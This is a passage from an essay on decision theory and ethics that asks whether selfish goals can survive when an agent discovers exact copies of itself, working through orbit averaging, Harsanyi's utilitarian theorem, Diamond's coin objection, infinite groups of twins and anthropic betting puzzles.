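*From Parfit to Invariance* (2025), a summary of McFadzean's announcement of the theorem, compares "me" to the origin of a coordinate system. Physicists need an origin to write anything down, but the laws of physics don't depend on where they put it. The analogy seems to me weaker than it looks, because many quantities in physics do depend on that choice. A suitcase on a moving train has speed zero for the passenger beside it and 100 kilometres per hour for someone on the platform, and both are right, because a rule converts one figure into the other. Wang and Lawry mention that a molecule's energy stays the same when the molecule rotates. The forces on its atoms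 rotate with it, but they are still legitimate physical quantities. A selfish goal resembles these forces because it changes in step when the twins are exchanged.

Wang and Lawry state that their test for symmetries does not require the values to be invariant. Even if both agents follow the same policy, exchanging them can change each agent's own values, though the set of values as a whole stays the same. If A has a prize and B doesn't, exchanging them makes A worse off and B better off by the same amount.

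Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, describes the selfish family in terms of programs. On Skalse's definition, an agent optimises a utility function if it pushes the world towards states with higher values. If two copies of a program with the goal "gain resources" run in one environment, each will push for resources of its own, so they optimise different utility functions despite having the same code.

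Robert Miles, commenting on the post, explains how this is possible. The code contains something like "maximise the resources that I control", which isn't a function from world states to numbers until someone specifies the agent. In the same comments, Vaniver imagines two clones, Alice and Bob, who fight over dollars because they want them in different wallets. Vaniver doubts that such a conflict could arise without some internal reference that picks out a different thing for each clone. Chris van Merwijk thinks that a difference in location is enough, and gives two identical worms as an example. But philh replies that on Skalse's definition the worms could share a utility function and act on it differently. The wallet case satisfies premises 1 to 3 and violates premise 4, whoever is right about the worms.

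The same is true of Armstrong's selfish copies of Sleeping Beauty, who all say "everything to me!" but disagree about which states of the world are better. Copies who want to maximise everyone's wellbeing do not disagree about this.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, gives an independent argument that selfishness extends to identical copies if the goal has no index. The paper tries to infer what an object in a simple physical world wants from the object's physical structure alone. The world is a grid of cells that changes in discrete steps, and a utility function assigns a number to its whole history. Oesterheld notes that if the inference uses only structure, identical objects at different times get identical utility functions. Any object that cared about its own happiness would then have to care equally about the happiness of its duplicates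 in the same place at other times.

Oesterheld treats this as a problem to fix, and includes the time step in the data the inference starts from. The utility function is still a function of whole histories, but the rule that produces it no longer depends on structure alone. Oesterheld could instead have given the duplicates one utility function and applied it, for each duplicate, only to the part of history after that duplicate comes into existence. That is a centred goal, and Oesterheld rejects it because in some decision problems the past depends on what an agent does now. Unlike McFadzean, Oesterheld gives up the dependence on structure alone to keep personal preferences.

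### Why insist on a single function?

A defender of invariance therefore needs a reason for premise 4, and de Blanc's setup provides one. De Blanc imagines a programmer who writes a utility function for one hand-made model and has it translated automatically to every other model before anyone turns the agent on. At that stage the rooms have no occupants, so "I" has no one to refer to. If the same program will run in both rooms, the programmer has to write one goal that serves in both.

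That makes a single function a natural choice but not a compulsory one. The programmer can write "maximise the resources that I control", as in Skalse's example, and let each machine fill in what "I" refers to when it starts. Updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a complete policy for all the observations it might make, uses a single function by definition. According to *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, the theory's utility function has no place for indexical values, which assumes away the question of what to do with the indexical values that humans seem to have.

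A better reason for premise 4, from the same post, is that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with such values would want to change them. A comment on *Where do selfish values come from?* gives an example. You are about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If you expect to become either copy with equal probability, the first option is worth half a unit to you on average and the second is worth 1 unit. But a selfish copy given the choice will take the 1 unit for itself. So before the copying, a selfish person would want to be less selfish afterwards.

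I find this persuasive as advice to people about to be copied, but it gives limited support to premise 4. The reason for the change is itself selfish, and it depends on a single earlier person having cared about both copies. The occupants of the two rooms may have no such common past. The offer also reaches only one of the copies, so they are no longer identical by the time anyone has to choose.

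In the comments on Skalse's post, cousin_it extends the argument to programs. On this view, a very smart agent would rewrite itself at startup, before it observes anything, and adopt a sum of all the copies' selfish utilities, weighted by its prior probability of being each copy. Skalse answers that any agents with different goals have a reason to merge them if enforcing cooperation takes fewer resources than fighting, so this reason isn't specific to agents with identical code. Cousin_it replies that identical programs reason identically before they observe anything, so they hardly need to bargain.

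Van Merwijk raises practical doubts. The agent may not know that it has copies, may need an external device to reprogram itself, or may have an architecture that makes its goal hard to change. Cousin_it then says that the proposal was mostly about idealised UDT agents. The argument may well work for those agents, but it describes a deal that selfish agents would make. It doesn't show that they were confused about their goals beforehand.

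### Goals that point to whoever carries them

Premise 3 faces a different objection. The agent stores its goal in a body, and that body may determine which twin the goal refers to. The comparison of a selfish goal to a file offset relies on this idea. An offset refers to different data if someone copies it to another computer, but it still refers to the same data if someone moves the whole computer.

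On this account, the link between the models includes the fact that this copy of the goal is in A's head. The swap would move the copy to B's head, so $sL \neq L$ and premise 3 fails.

A defender can answer that an uncentred description of the link contains both heads, with the same goal in each. Swapping the occupants leaves that description unchanged. To favour A, someone has to say "this copy", and "this" is another indexical. McFadzean (2025), in *Against the Recovery of Egoism*, makes the same reply to several attempts to rescue selfishness. Each attempt uses a property that supposedly only one individual has, and makes that individual the object of the goal. If a twin has the property too, choosing between them requires an indexical. Otherwise, McFadzean calls the goal brittle, because a better model might reveal such a twin.

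Someone could say that "I" means the process that continues from the agent's present state. McFadzean answers that a process can branch, and then both branches continue it. That is a fair point about branching, but each occupant of the two rooms has only one future. Someone could also propose that the agent values what happens near its own location. McFadzean objects that coordinates are arbitrary and that physical laws don't depend on them. This works against a goal that mentions absolute coordinates, but a file offset is a relative address, and the distance between a goal and the person carrying it is the same in any coordinate system.

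*Key Concepts*, a guide to McFadzean's framework, lists "No privileged self-pointer" as a requirement separate from representation invariance. This is only weak evidence that invariance alone doesn't exclude goals that point to their carriers, since the listed requirements may overlap.

The defender's stronger reply is that the two occupants run the same program on the same data, so their translations must produce the same output. If that output is a table of values for the four states, both get the same table, and no single table can be selfish for both. For example, a table representing the goal "A gets the prize" would be right for A, but it would have B working for A.

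This reply succeeds against anyone who accepts premise 4. Someone who rejects premise 4 can let both programs output the same words, "a prize for me", with a different reference in each program. Someone making the file-offset objection then no longer needs to deny premise 3, because the outputs are identical and the selfish family satisfies the symmetry. They instead deny that the translation has to end in a single function of uncentred worlds.

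A critic could keep the attack on premise 3 by using a suggestion from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* explains her view that people have "active self-names", mental names for the person whose behaviour they know how to control directly. Millikan thinks such a name isn't an indexical, because its reference doesn't depend on the context of use. If A's self-name refers to A because it is connected to A's muscles, then A's goal can be a plain function of worlds, and B's goal can be a different one. The defender can still reply that the model contains both connections and that its structure favours neither, but a rule based only on that structure leaves out something that each occupant uses whenever it moves its own hand.

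Pointing also has awkward cases. One commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* asks what happens if the agent is a device in someone's backpack, so that the goal and the person it concerns are in different bodies. Another asks about a selfish agent that builds an AI to look after it. If the agent copies "maximise my welfare" into the new machine word for word, the machine will look after itself. The agent has to write something like "maximise the welfare of whoever built you" instead. The occupants of the two rooms could both write the same instruction, and each would get a machine that served its own builder.

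It might still seem that an agent has to know which occupant it is before it can pursue "my welfare". In an exactly symmetric model it doesn't. Wang and Lawry show that if a symmetry $g$ sends agent $i$ to agent $j$ and also preserves the prior over starting states, then

$$J_j(g \cdot \pi) = J_i(\pi),$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s expected return when everyone follows the joint policy $\pi$. If the twins follow the same policy, exchanging them leaves $\pi$ unchanged, so their expected returns are equal. In the two rooms with buttons, pressing improves either occupant's chance of a prize by the same amount, so an occupant who wants only its own prize can work out that it should press without knowing whether it is A or B.

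## Computing the orbit average

Invariance rules out "A's welfare" and "B's welfare" but leaves many other goals standing. Algebra has a standard way to turn a function that changes under a symmetry into one that does not: apply every symmetry in the group, evaluate the function each time, and take the mean. For a utility function $U$ and a finite group $G$ of model symmetries, this gives

$$(RU)(w)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}U(gw),$$

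where $|G|$ is the number of symmetries and $gw$ is the world that $g$ turns $w$ into. The function $RU$ is the orbit average of $U$. Algebraists call $R$ the Reynolds operator, after Osborne Reynolds, who used averages of a related kind to study turbulence in the 1890s.

In the two rooms, the group contains only the identity and the swap, so a world's new value is the mean of its old value and the old value of its mirror image. Starting from the goal "A gets the prize":

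| World | Old value | Old value after the swap | Orbit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gets a prize | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A gets a prize | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only B gets a prize | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both get a prize | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Starting from "B gets the prize" exchanges the two middle columns and leaves the last one as it is.

### Why the result is invariant, and why only the twins matter

To prove that $RU$ is always invariant, take any symmetry $h$ and evaluate $RU$ at $hw$:

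$$(RU)(hw)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}U(ghw).$$

As $g$ runs through the group, $gh$ also runs through every element exactly once, because $gh=g'h$ implies $g=g'$. The sum therefore has the same terms in a different order, and $(RU)(hw)=(RU)(w)$. Oliveira's *Lecture 16* (2021) gives essentially this proof for polynomials. If $U$ is already invariant, every term equals $U(w)$, so averaging leaves $U$ unchanged. Averaging twice therefore has the same effect as averaging once, which MathWorld's *Reynolds Operator* writes as $R^2=R$.

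The formula averages over symmetries, but for a selfish goal the result is an average over twins. Let $u_i$ be the selfish utility of twin $i$, and let $U=u_A$. The twins' utilities are equivariant, so

$$u_A(gw)=u_{g^{-1}A}(w),$$

where $g^{-1}$ undoes $g$. In words, A's welfare after the relabelling is the earlier welfare of whichever twin $g$ moves into A's place. As $g$ runs through the group, $g^{-1}A$ lands on each twin equally often, once for every symmetry in A's stabiliser. The repetitions cancel against $|G|$, and with $n$ agents in A's orbit,

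$$(RU)(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(w).$$

The same count applied to worlds shows that $(RU)(w)$ is also the mean of $U$ over the orbit of $w$.

Oliveira's worked example averages the polynomial $x_1$ over all six permutations of three variables. Each variable appears twice, and the result is $(x_1+x_2+x_3)/3$. In the ring of three rooms, only the three rotations are symmetries, so each variable appears once, and the result is the same. An agent that knows who its twins are therefore doesn't need a full list of the symmetries.

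If all the twins fare equally well in some world, the average of their utilities is just the utility each of them has, so that world keeps its old value. Only worlds in which the twins fare differently get a new one. For two twins, we can see what the average discards by splitting A's utility into two parts:

$$u_A=\tfrac12(u_A+u_B)+\tfrac12(u_A-u_B).$$

Swapping the copies leaves the first part unchanged and reverses the sign of the second, so averaging keeps the first part and cancels the second. A purely competitive goal, such as "have more than my twin", has no first part, so its orbit average is zero in every world and the agent ends up with no preferences.

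Averaging can reverse a preference when the goal is partly competitive. Suppose a speaker who would rather be the only one to find gold values finding it alone at 3, both twins finding it at 2, and any world where the speaker finds none at 0. After averaging, a lone find is worth 1.5 whichever twin makes it, while both finding gold is still worth 2, so the agent now prefers that both find it.

Averaging changes the goal as little as possible in one respect. *Dimensionless machine learning* (2022) shows that $RU$ is the invariant function closest to $U$ when distance is the mean squared difference between the functions' values, weighted by invariant probabilities of the worlds. If the probabilities are not invariant, the closest invariant function can be different. For example, if A presses its button and B waits, "only A gets a prize" has probability 0.81 and "only B gets a prize" has probability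 0.01. Under those weights, the invariant function closest to "A gets the prize" gives a single prize a value of about 0.99.

Engineers use the same fact to improve trained models. According to *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026), averaging a model's predictions over the symmetries of a problem can't increase the expected error, under similar conditions. That guarantee requires a correct answer that has the symmetry. A selfish agent isn't estimating an unknown correct goal, so this result gives it only closeness to the old goal.

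### The only linear translation

There is a stronger argument for the average. Let $T$ be a rule that turns any utility function on the worlds into an invariant one, and suppose that it meets three conditions:

- $T$ is linear, so $T(aU+bV)=aT(U)+bT(V)$ for any numbers $a$ and $b$.
- $T$ leaves functions that are already invariant alone.
- $T$ ignores which twin's utility it started from, so it returns the same result for $U$ as for any version of $U$ that a symmetry has relabelled.

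In the two-room case, these conditions determine the value $v$ of a single prize after translation. Since $T$ gives the same result for either twin, $T(u_A)$ and $T(u_B)$ both assign $v$ to a single prize. The sum $u_A+u_B$ counts the prizes. This count is invariant, so $T$ does not change it, and a single prize still counts as 1. By linearity, $v+v=1$, so $v=1/2$.

The general proof takes one line. Write $U_g$ for the function with $U_g(w)=U(gw)$. Then

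$$RU=T(RU)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}T(U_g)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}T(U)=T(U).$$

The first step holds because $RU$ is invariant, the second because $T$ is linear, and the third because $T$ ignores the relabelling.

Each condition is necessary. Consider a rule that gives both single-prize worlds whatever value the old function gave to "only A gets a prize". It is linear and leaves invariant functions alone, but it turns "A gets the prize" into "at least one of us gets a prize" and "B gets the prize" into "both of us do". The orbit sum is linear and ignores which twin it started from, but it doubles the value of every invariant function. (For a fixed number of twins this makes no difference to the agent's choices, though it can when the number varies.)

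Two of the conditions have good support. A goal such as "at least one occupant gets a prize" does not contain the word "I", so discovering a twin gives no reason to change it. And a rule that depended on which twin it started from would depend on labels. The symmetry argument gives no comparable support for linearity.

### Invariant goals that do not average

Without linearity, the agent has many alternatives. It could value a world by the welfare of its best-off twin or its worst-off twin. The second rule resembles the philosopher John Rawls's proposal for societies, which *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) contrasts with averaging. The agent could also apply a concave function, one that rises ever more slowly, so that gains to a twin who already has a lot count for less. For example, it could average the square roots of the twins' utilities and then square the result, so that a world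 where all twins have equal utility keeps its value.

Or it could weight the twins by rank. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe a rule named after the Gini index of inequality, which for two people gives the worse-off person three times the weight of the better-off one. They also use a pair of unequal outcomes, 9 and 81 against 25 and 64, to show how rules of this kind can disagree with an average. Here the same numbers stand for the twins' utilities:

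| Rule | One twin has 1, the other 0 | 9 and 81 | 25 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit average | 0.5 | 45 | 44.5 |
| Best-off twin | 1 | 81 | 64 |
| Worst-off twin | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Square roots | 0.25 | 36 | 42.25 |
| Gini weights | 0.25 | 27 | 34.75 |

All five rules are invariant because none depends on which twin has which utility. The average and the best-off rule rank 9 and 81 above 25 and 64, while the other three rank 25 and 64 higher.

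Another alternative is to count identical experiences once, on the view that a second person having exactly the same experience adds no value. For two twins, averaging over distinct experiences gives the same numbers as the orbit average. For three twins it can differ. If two get a prize worth 1 and the third gets nothing, there are two distinct experiences, and their mean is 1/2 instead of 2/3. If one winner's prize is then reduced to 0.999, there are three distinct experiences with a mean of about 0.67, so the agent judges that the world has improved although one twin is worse off and nobody is better off. Someone attracted to this view would need a version that counts two nearly identical experiences as only slightly more than one.

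### What gambles add

Requiring the new goal to match the old one in every world where the selfish readings agree does not determine the value $v$ of a single prize. But the agent also has to choose between gambles, and the selfish readings can agree about a gamble even when they disagree about the worlds it could lead to.

Suppose a fair coin decides who gets a prize, and the agent can choose between two plans:

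| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Both get a prize | Neither gets a prize |
| Split | Only A gets a prize | Only B gets a prize |

Each occupant has a probability of 1/2 of getting a prize under either plan. So "A gets the prize" is indifferent between the plans, and so is "B gets the prize". If the translated goal is indifferent too, and the agent maximises expected utility, then

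$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\tfrac12 v+\tfrac12 v,$$

and a single prize is worth 1/2.

This is a small case of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It assumes that each individual evaluates gambles by expected utility, that the group does so as well, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. (Economists call the last assumption Pareto indifference.) The group's utility $V$ must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

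$$V=c_1u_1+\dots+c_nu_n+b.$$

Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, proves this geometrically. The proof treats each utility function as a vector that lists its value in each world. If $V$ were not a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and a constant, part of it would lie at right angles to all of them. Shifting probability between worlds in that direction would change the expected value of $V$ without changing any individual's expected utility, which contradicts Pareto indifference. In the two-room case, the only such direction moves probability from the two single-prize worlds to "both" and "neither", which is the difference between the split plan and the matched plan.

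The equal weights come from invariance, not from Harsanyi's theorem. Applying $R$ to both sides of the equation leaves $V$ unchanged, because $V$ is invariant, and turns every $u_i$ into the orbit average. Therefore $V$ is the orbit average multiplied by $c_1+\dots+c_n$, plus $b$. Keeping the old values for no prizes and two prizes sets the multiplier to 1 and $b$ to 0.

The alternatives to averaging fail because their rankings depend on whether the twins win together, which matters to neither twin. A worst-off rule gives the matched plan 1/2 and the split plan 0. It would still rank the matched plan higher if that plan gave both twins the prize with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, even though each twin would then have a better chance under the split plan. The square-root rule would rank them the same way. The best-off rule has the opposite fault, since it can rank a split plan above a matched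 one that gives both twins a better chance. It's hard to see any of these rules as expressing the selfish agent's original goal.

Critics have attacked Harsanyi's theorem on several grounds, some of which matter less for twins than for people in general:

- According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), the original proof contains a mistake. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, identify an unstated assumption, that any outcome for one person can occur with any outcome for another. The two rooms satisfy it, and later proofs, including Hänni's, do without it.
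- The theorem breaks down when people disagree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that two people with different utilities must then have identical beliefs if the group is to satisfy all the conditions. The twins share one world model, so they do have identical beliefs.
- The theorem is about utilities that represent choices between gambles, and these need not measure welfare. The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* presses a related point with holiday packages: a ranking can't be linear both in a trip's distance and in the logarithm of that distance.

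The last objection, which Mongin and Pivato trace to the economist Amartya Sen, seriously weakens Harsanyi's claim to have supported utilitarianism. It is less of a problem for the orbit average, because the translation starts from a utility function that the agent already uses to evaluate gambles. If the agent was cautious about its own welfare, its utility was already a concave function of welfare, and the average reflects that caution. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, summing such utilities gives priority to the worse off.

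*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) criticizes Harsanyi's assumptions for forcing a society to have the same attitude to risk as its members, when it might have good reason to be more cautious. This is a fair criticism for a society, but the requirement is closer to an advantage when translating a selfish goal, because an agent that became more cautious on learning that it had a twin would have acquired a new goal.

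Pareto indifference is more questionable. Hänni suspects that some groups reasonably hold preferences that none of their members hold. But the agent's old goal concerned only its own prize, so a preference for matched prizes would have to come from outside that goal.

### Diamond's coin

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection to Harsanyi. Suppose we can either give a single prize to A for certain or toss a fair coin to decide between A and B. The orbit average gives both options a value of 1/2. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives B a fair chance. Mongin and Pivato mention a similar case from Mark Machina, in which a mother with one present and two children prefers to draw lots.

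Diamond's objection applies to every invariant goal, including the best-off and worst-off rules as well as the average. Any such goal gives the two single-prize worlds the same value $v$, so a coin toss between them is also worth $v$, whether $v$ is 0, 1/2 or 1. Mongin and Pivato note that this result doesn't depend on expected utility. It requires only that the agent treats two gambles as equally good when their outcomes are equally good however the coin lands.

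To satisfy Diamond, an agent has to evaluate gambles differently. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One example is the mean of A's and B's chances of a prize minus a quarter of the squared difference between them. This function assigns 1/2 to the coin toss and 1/4 to a guaranteed prize for A. It also gives the matched and split plans the same value, so the argument for the average needs expected utility as well as Pareto indifference.

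Mongin and Pivato describe another rule, from Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, which scores a gamble by the lowest of several weighted averages. With one set of weights, the matched plan scores 0.5, the coin toss for a single prize 0.4, and the certain prize for A 0.3. That ordering rewards both equal chances and equal outcomes, but the weights are difficult to choose.

Someone who wants fairness also has to decide whether they want equal prospects or equal outcomes. In a case from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one option gives 3 to A and 1 to B for certain, and the other uses a coin toss to decide who gets 4 and who gets 0. Both options have an orbit average of 2, but the coin toss makes A's and B's prospects equal and their outcomes more unequal.

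The first of Harsanyi's two replies was that people who act for others should follow, if anything, "higher standards of rationality" than they follow in private. Sen answered that a higher standard of rationality need not include the axiom in dispute. Sen seems right, and Harsanyi's reply does little to support his case.

The second reply was that B had already had a fair chance, in the lottery that decided who was born as A and who as B. For ordinary people this lottery is a fiction, and Simon Grant and colleagues argue that chances of being someone needn't follow the same rules as chances of getting something. The reply works rather better for exact twins, because if they follow the same policy in a symmetric model, a process that gives a prize to A was just as likely from the start to give it to B.

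A selfish agent whose goal is "I get the prize" has no preference about how the prize is allocated. An agent that does mind being passed over without a chance can include this in its description of worlds, so that losing a fair draw is better for B than never entering one. The average will then favour the coin.

### Drawing one twin at random

Suppose the agent draws one of its twins uniformly at random and adopts that twin's selfish utility. Before the draw, the expected value of a world $w$ is $\frac1n\sum_i u_i(w)$, which is the orbit average. Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem uses the same calculation. An observer who maximises expected utility and has an equal chance of being anyone will rank societies by their average utility.

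Two difficulties with that theorem don't arise for twins. Mongin and Pivato doubt that an observer can take on the preferences of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but one twin already has the other's preferences. Rawls and others object to treating ignorance as an equal chance, but a physical lottery's chances are equal by construction.

Although the values agree before the draw, the agent's behaviour afterwards can differ. Suppose it can give A 10 and B nothing, give B 10 and A nothing, or give both 6. An agent that maximises the orbit average gives both 6, since the alternatives average 5. An agent that has drawn A gives A 10. Before the draw, each twin expects 6 from the averaging agent and 5 from the one that draws, so both would prefer the agent to average. The drawing procedure treats the twins alike, but the goal it produces isn't invariant.

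*A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (Armstrong, 2017) derives the average from an agent's uncertainty about its own values. The agent thinks its true utility function is equally likely to be $u$ or $v$, and a symmetry exchanges the two. Armstrong says the agent should maximise $u+v$ because nothing distinguishes them. He calls this use of symmetry fragile because it does not apply if the probabilities are 49 and 51 per cent.

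Armstrong's remedy is to treat $u$ and $v$ as a single utility function on a relabelled set of options, with ordinary uncertainty about which relabelling is correct. The agent then maximises the probability-weighted sum of the two functions. A commenter, owencb, suspects that this method reaches a result its assumptions don't justify, and that different labels would give a different answer. Armstrong replies that the answer would be the same.

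For the two rooms, this means an agent with probability $p$ of being A should value a prize for A at $p$ and a prize for B at $1-p$. This valuation is the orbit average when $p=1/2$. At any other probability the valuation isn't invariant, so an agent that reaches the average this way will give it up as soon as it gets evidence about which room it is in.

### Infinitely many twins

The formula for $R$ divides by the number of symmetries, so it needs a finite group. If the group is infinite but the agent has only finitely many twins, a selfish goal can still be averaged by taking the plain average of the twins' utilities. Every symmetry rearranges the twins, so this average stays the same.

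Some infinite sets of twins also allow an average. For example, a circular corridor could have an identical occupant at every angle, with every rotation a symmetry. The rotations form a compact group, and every compact group has a uniform probability distribution, called normalised Haar measure. The average is then an integral over that distribution instead of a sum. If the occupants of a third of the circle get prizes, the average is 1/3.

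Suppose there is an endless row of identical rooms, one for each integer, and the symmetries move everyone the same number of rooms along. The total number of prizes is infinite whether every occupant or only every second occupant gets one, so it can't be used to compare the two cases. There is also no uniform probability over the rooms, because the probabilities would have to add up to 1. They would add up to 0 if each room had probability 0, and to infinity if each had the same positive probability.

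*Dimensionless machine learning* has a similar problem with changes of units, which can multiply a quantity by any positive number. No probability distribution is invariant under all these changes, and the averaging operator that the paper constructs using complex numbers no longer gives the closest invariant function. *Optimization hierarchies for extremal geometry through complete positivity* (2026) also finds that, for some non-compact groups, a closest invariant function exists but the averaging formula doesn't produce it.

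We can still define an average over the endless row of rooms if we don't require probabilities to add up across infinitely many rooms. An invariant mean assigns a number to every bounded list of utilities. The mean is linear, its value stays within the range of the utilities, and it doesn't change when everyone moves the same number of rooms along the row. A group that has such a mean is called amenable. All finite groups are amenable, and so is the group of shifts of the endless row.

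Some groups have no invariant mean. An example comes from a building in which each room has four doors, marked north, south, east and west, and the only way back to a room is to retrace your steps. One can divide the rooms into a few sets and, using only symmetries of the building, move those sets so that they cover the building twice. An invariant mean would then have to assign the whole building both 1 and 2, which is impossible.

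Even where invariant means exist, they may give different values. If every second room in the row has a prize, they all give 1/2. But suppose ever longer stretches of rooms with prizes alternate with ever longer stretches of empty ones. One invariant mean, built from the full stretches, gives this world the value 1. Another, built from the empty stretches, gives it 0. Others give every value in between, and the symmetry of the row provides no reason to choose one mean over another.

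Every invariant mean assigns a single prize a value of zero. If a prize in one room had some positive value $m$, then by invariance a prize in any other room would also have value $m$, and by linearity $k$ prizes would have value $km$. For a large enough $k$, this would exceed 1, the maximum value of a world. An agent that adopts an invariant mean as its goal is therefore indifferent to whether it gets a prize, and to whether a million of its copies do, as long as the rest of the row stays the same.

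## Choosing between the average and the sum

If the agent knows exactly how many twins it has, averaging and summing lead to the same choices. With $n$ twins, the orbit sum is $n$ times the orbit average in every world, and multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes no comparison between gambles. In the two rooms, for example, both goals rate one prize for certain as highly as a fair coin toss between two prizes and none. So when the number of twins is fixed, the uniqueness result's selection of the average over the sum only sets the scale of the utility function.

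The scale does matter if the agent wants something besides its own welfare. Suppose it values a chocolate bar for itself as much as a new tree on the other side of the world, and then discovers it has nine twins. A bar for each of the ten is worth ten trees to an agent that sums and one tree to an agent that averages. A bar for only one of them is worth one tree if the agent sums and a tenth of a tree if it averages.

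### A coupon that pays on tails

The two goals also part when the agent doesn't know how many twins it has, because $n$ then differs from world to world. Armstrong puts a price on the difference. Each person whom the incubator makes, one on heads or two on tails, can pay £$x$ for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and welfare is linear in money. (Armstrong has an unconscious machine sell the coupons, because a thoroughly altruistic buyer would otherwise have to count the seller's loss.)

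In Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, an agent keeps the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2 and picks the choice with the best expected result, given how other agents' choices go along with its own. The theory doesn't address how confident each person should be that the coin landed heads, which is where most writing on such cases begins. Two identical people in identical rooms will answer alike, so either both buy or neither does. Armstrong calls a restriction of this kind a linking, and calls it self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. "We will both do the same thing" is self-confirming, but "We will do opposite things" isn't, since two identical people who believed it would still act alike. An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility.

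If the goal is the sum of the copies' gains, buying costs one person $x$ on heads and gives two people $1-x$ each on tails. Its expected value is

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x,$$

so the agent buys at any price below £2/3. If the goal is the average over the copies that exist, the tails world counts for $1-x$ instead of $2(1-x)$, and the expected value is

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12-x.$$

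This agent will pay at most 50p. At 60p, the first calculation gives an expected gain of 10p, while this agent's gives an expected loss of 10p.

With $n$ copies on tails and one on heads, the sum gives an expected value of $\tfrac12\bigl(n-(n+1)x\bigr)$, so the highest price is £$n/(n+1)$, which is 90p for nine copies and 99p for ninety-nine. With the average, the highest price is £1/2 for any $n$.

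For large $n$ the gap becomes very wide. In the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, physicists don't know whether the universe has a trillion observers or a trillion trillion times as many. A philosopher bets on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one, before anyone has done the experiment that would settle the question. Armstrong supposes that the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one a trillion trillion of them. Whether the bet is reasonable then depends on what the philosophers want. If they care about their total winnings, it is reasonable, because all of them win it in the large universe. If they care about the average, they should accept only even odds.

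### Whether the right probability can decide

A person who cared only about her own gain would pay up to £2/3 if she thought tails twice as likely as heads, and up to £1/2 if she thought them equally likely. One might therefore try to work out the correct probability first and use it to choose the goal.

Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, puts both probabilities into one mathematical framework. The "thirder" measure weights each world by its number of observers, $X$, so the probability of an event $F$ becomes

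$$P_{\text{thirder}}(F)=\frac{E(1_F X)}{E(X)},$$

where $E$ is the expectation under the coin's ordinary odds and $1_F$ is 1 if $F$ happens and 0 otherwise. For the incubator this gives heads 1/3. The "halfer" measure leaves the coin at 1/2. Barlow proves that the two measures coincide when every world with any observers has the same number of them, which is also when summing and averaging agree.

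This is no accident. If everyone in a world gains the same amount $c$, the expected sum is

$$E(Xc)=E(X)\,E_{\text{thirder}}(c).$$

An agent that sums the copies' gains and uses the coin's ordinary odds therefore acts like an agent that cares about one person's gain and uses thirder odds. An agent must not combine the sum with thirder odds, because that counts the extra copy twice. A person who gave tails a probability of 2/3 and also added both copies' gains would calculate her expected gain from buying the coupon at price $x$ as $\tfrac13(-x)+\tfrac23\cdot2(1-x)$, and would pay up to 80p.

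Barlow argues for the thirder measure mainly by imagining that someone outside Sleeping Beauty's experiment rings her cell on Monday and she answers. They can now share everything they know, so they should agree about the coin. The caller knew that Beauty would be awake on Monday however the coin landed, so still thinks heads has probability 1/2. On the halfer measure, Beauty's probability for heads is now 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet.

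That is a strong argument about belief, but it doesn't settle which goal Beauty should have. As Barlow says of arguments from betting, the result depends on how Beauty regards the gains and losses of her other copies. If an averaging Beauty accepts the argument, the most she is willing to pay changes between Sunday and waking. On Sunday she would want her later selves to pay no more than £1/2. When she wakes up and thinks tails twice as likely as heads, she values buying the coupon for £$x$ at $\tfrac13(-x)+\tfrac23(1-x)$ and is willing to pay up to £2/3. Anthropic decision theory avoids this conflict by keeping the probability of tails at 1/2 throughout.

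Another of Barlow's examples, which comes from Pittard, is a bigger problem for the average. Four people go to sleep, and a random draw makes one of them the Waker. The experimenters wake the Waker three times in the night, each time with a different one of the others, and afterwards make both forget it. When A wakes with B, it seems obvious that each is equally likely to be the Waker. Under the halfer measure, however, A assigns probability 1/4 to being the Waker herself and 3/4 to B being the Waker, while B does the opposite, even though they can share what they know.

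The same conflict appears if we replace beliefs with bets. At each awakening, a bookmaker gives each person awake 30p, and she must give him £1 if she is the Waker. Suppose A cares about her average gain per awakening. She has a 1/4 chance of being the Waker and losing 70p on average, and a 3/4 chance of gaining 30p. She expects to gain 5p, so she accepts, and so do the other three. But every pair includes the Waker, so the bookmaker pays out 60p and collects £1 each time. The four are certain to lose £1.20 between them by morning. If A summed over her awakenings, she would count the 70p loss three times and refuse.

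Averaging over all four people's awakenings would also lead to refusal. There are six awakenings whoever the Waker is, so the average is the total loss divided by six. The problem comes from dividing by a number that depends on the outcome.

### Physical and psychological selfishness

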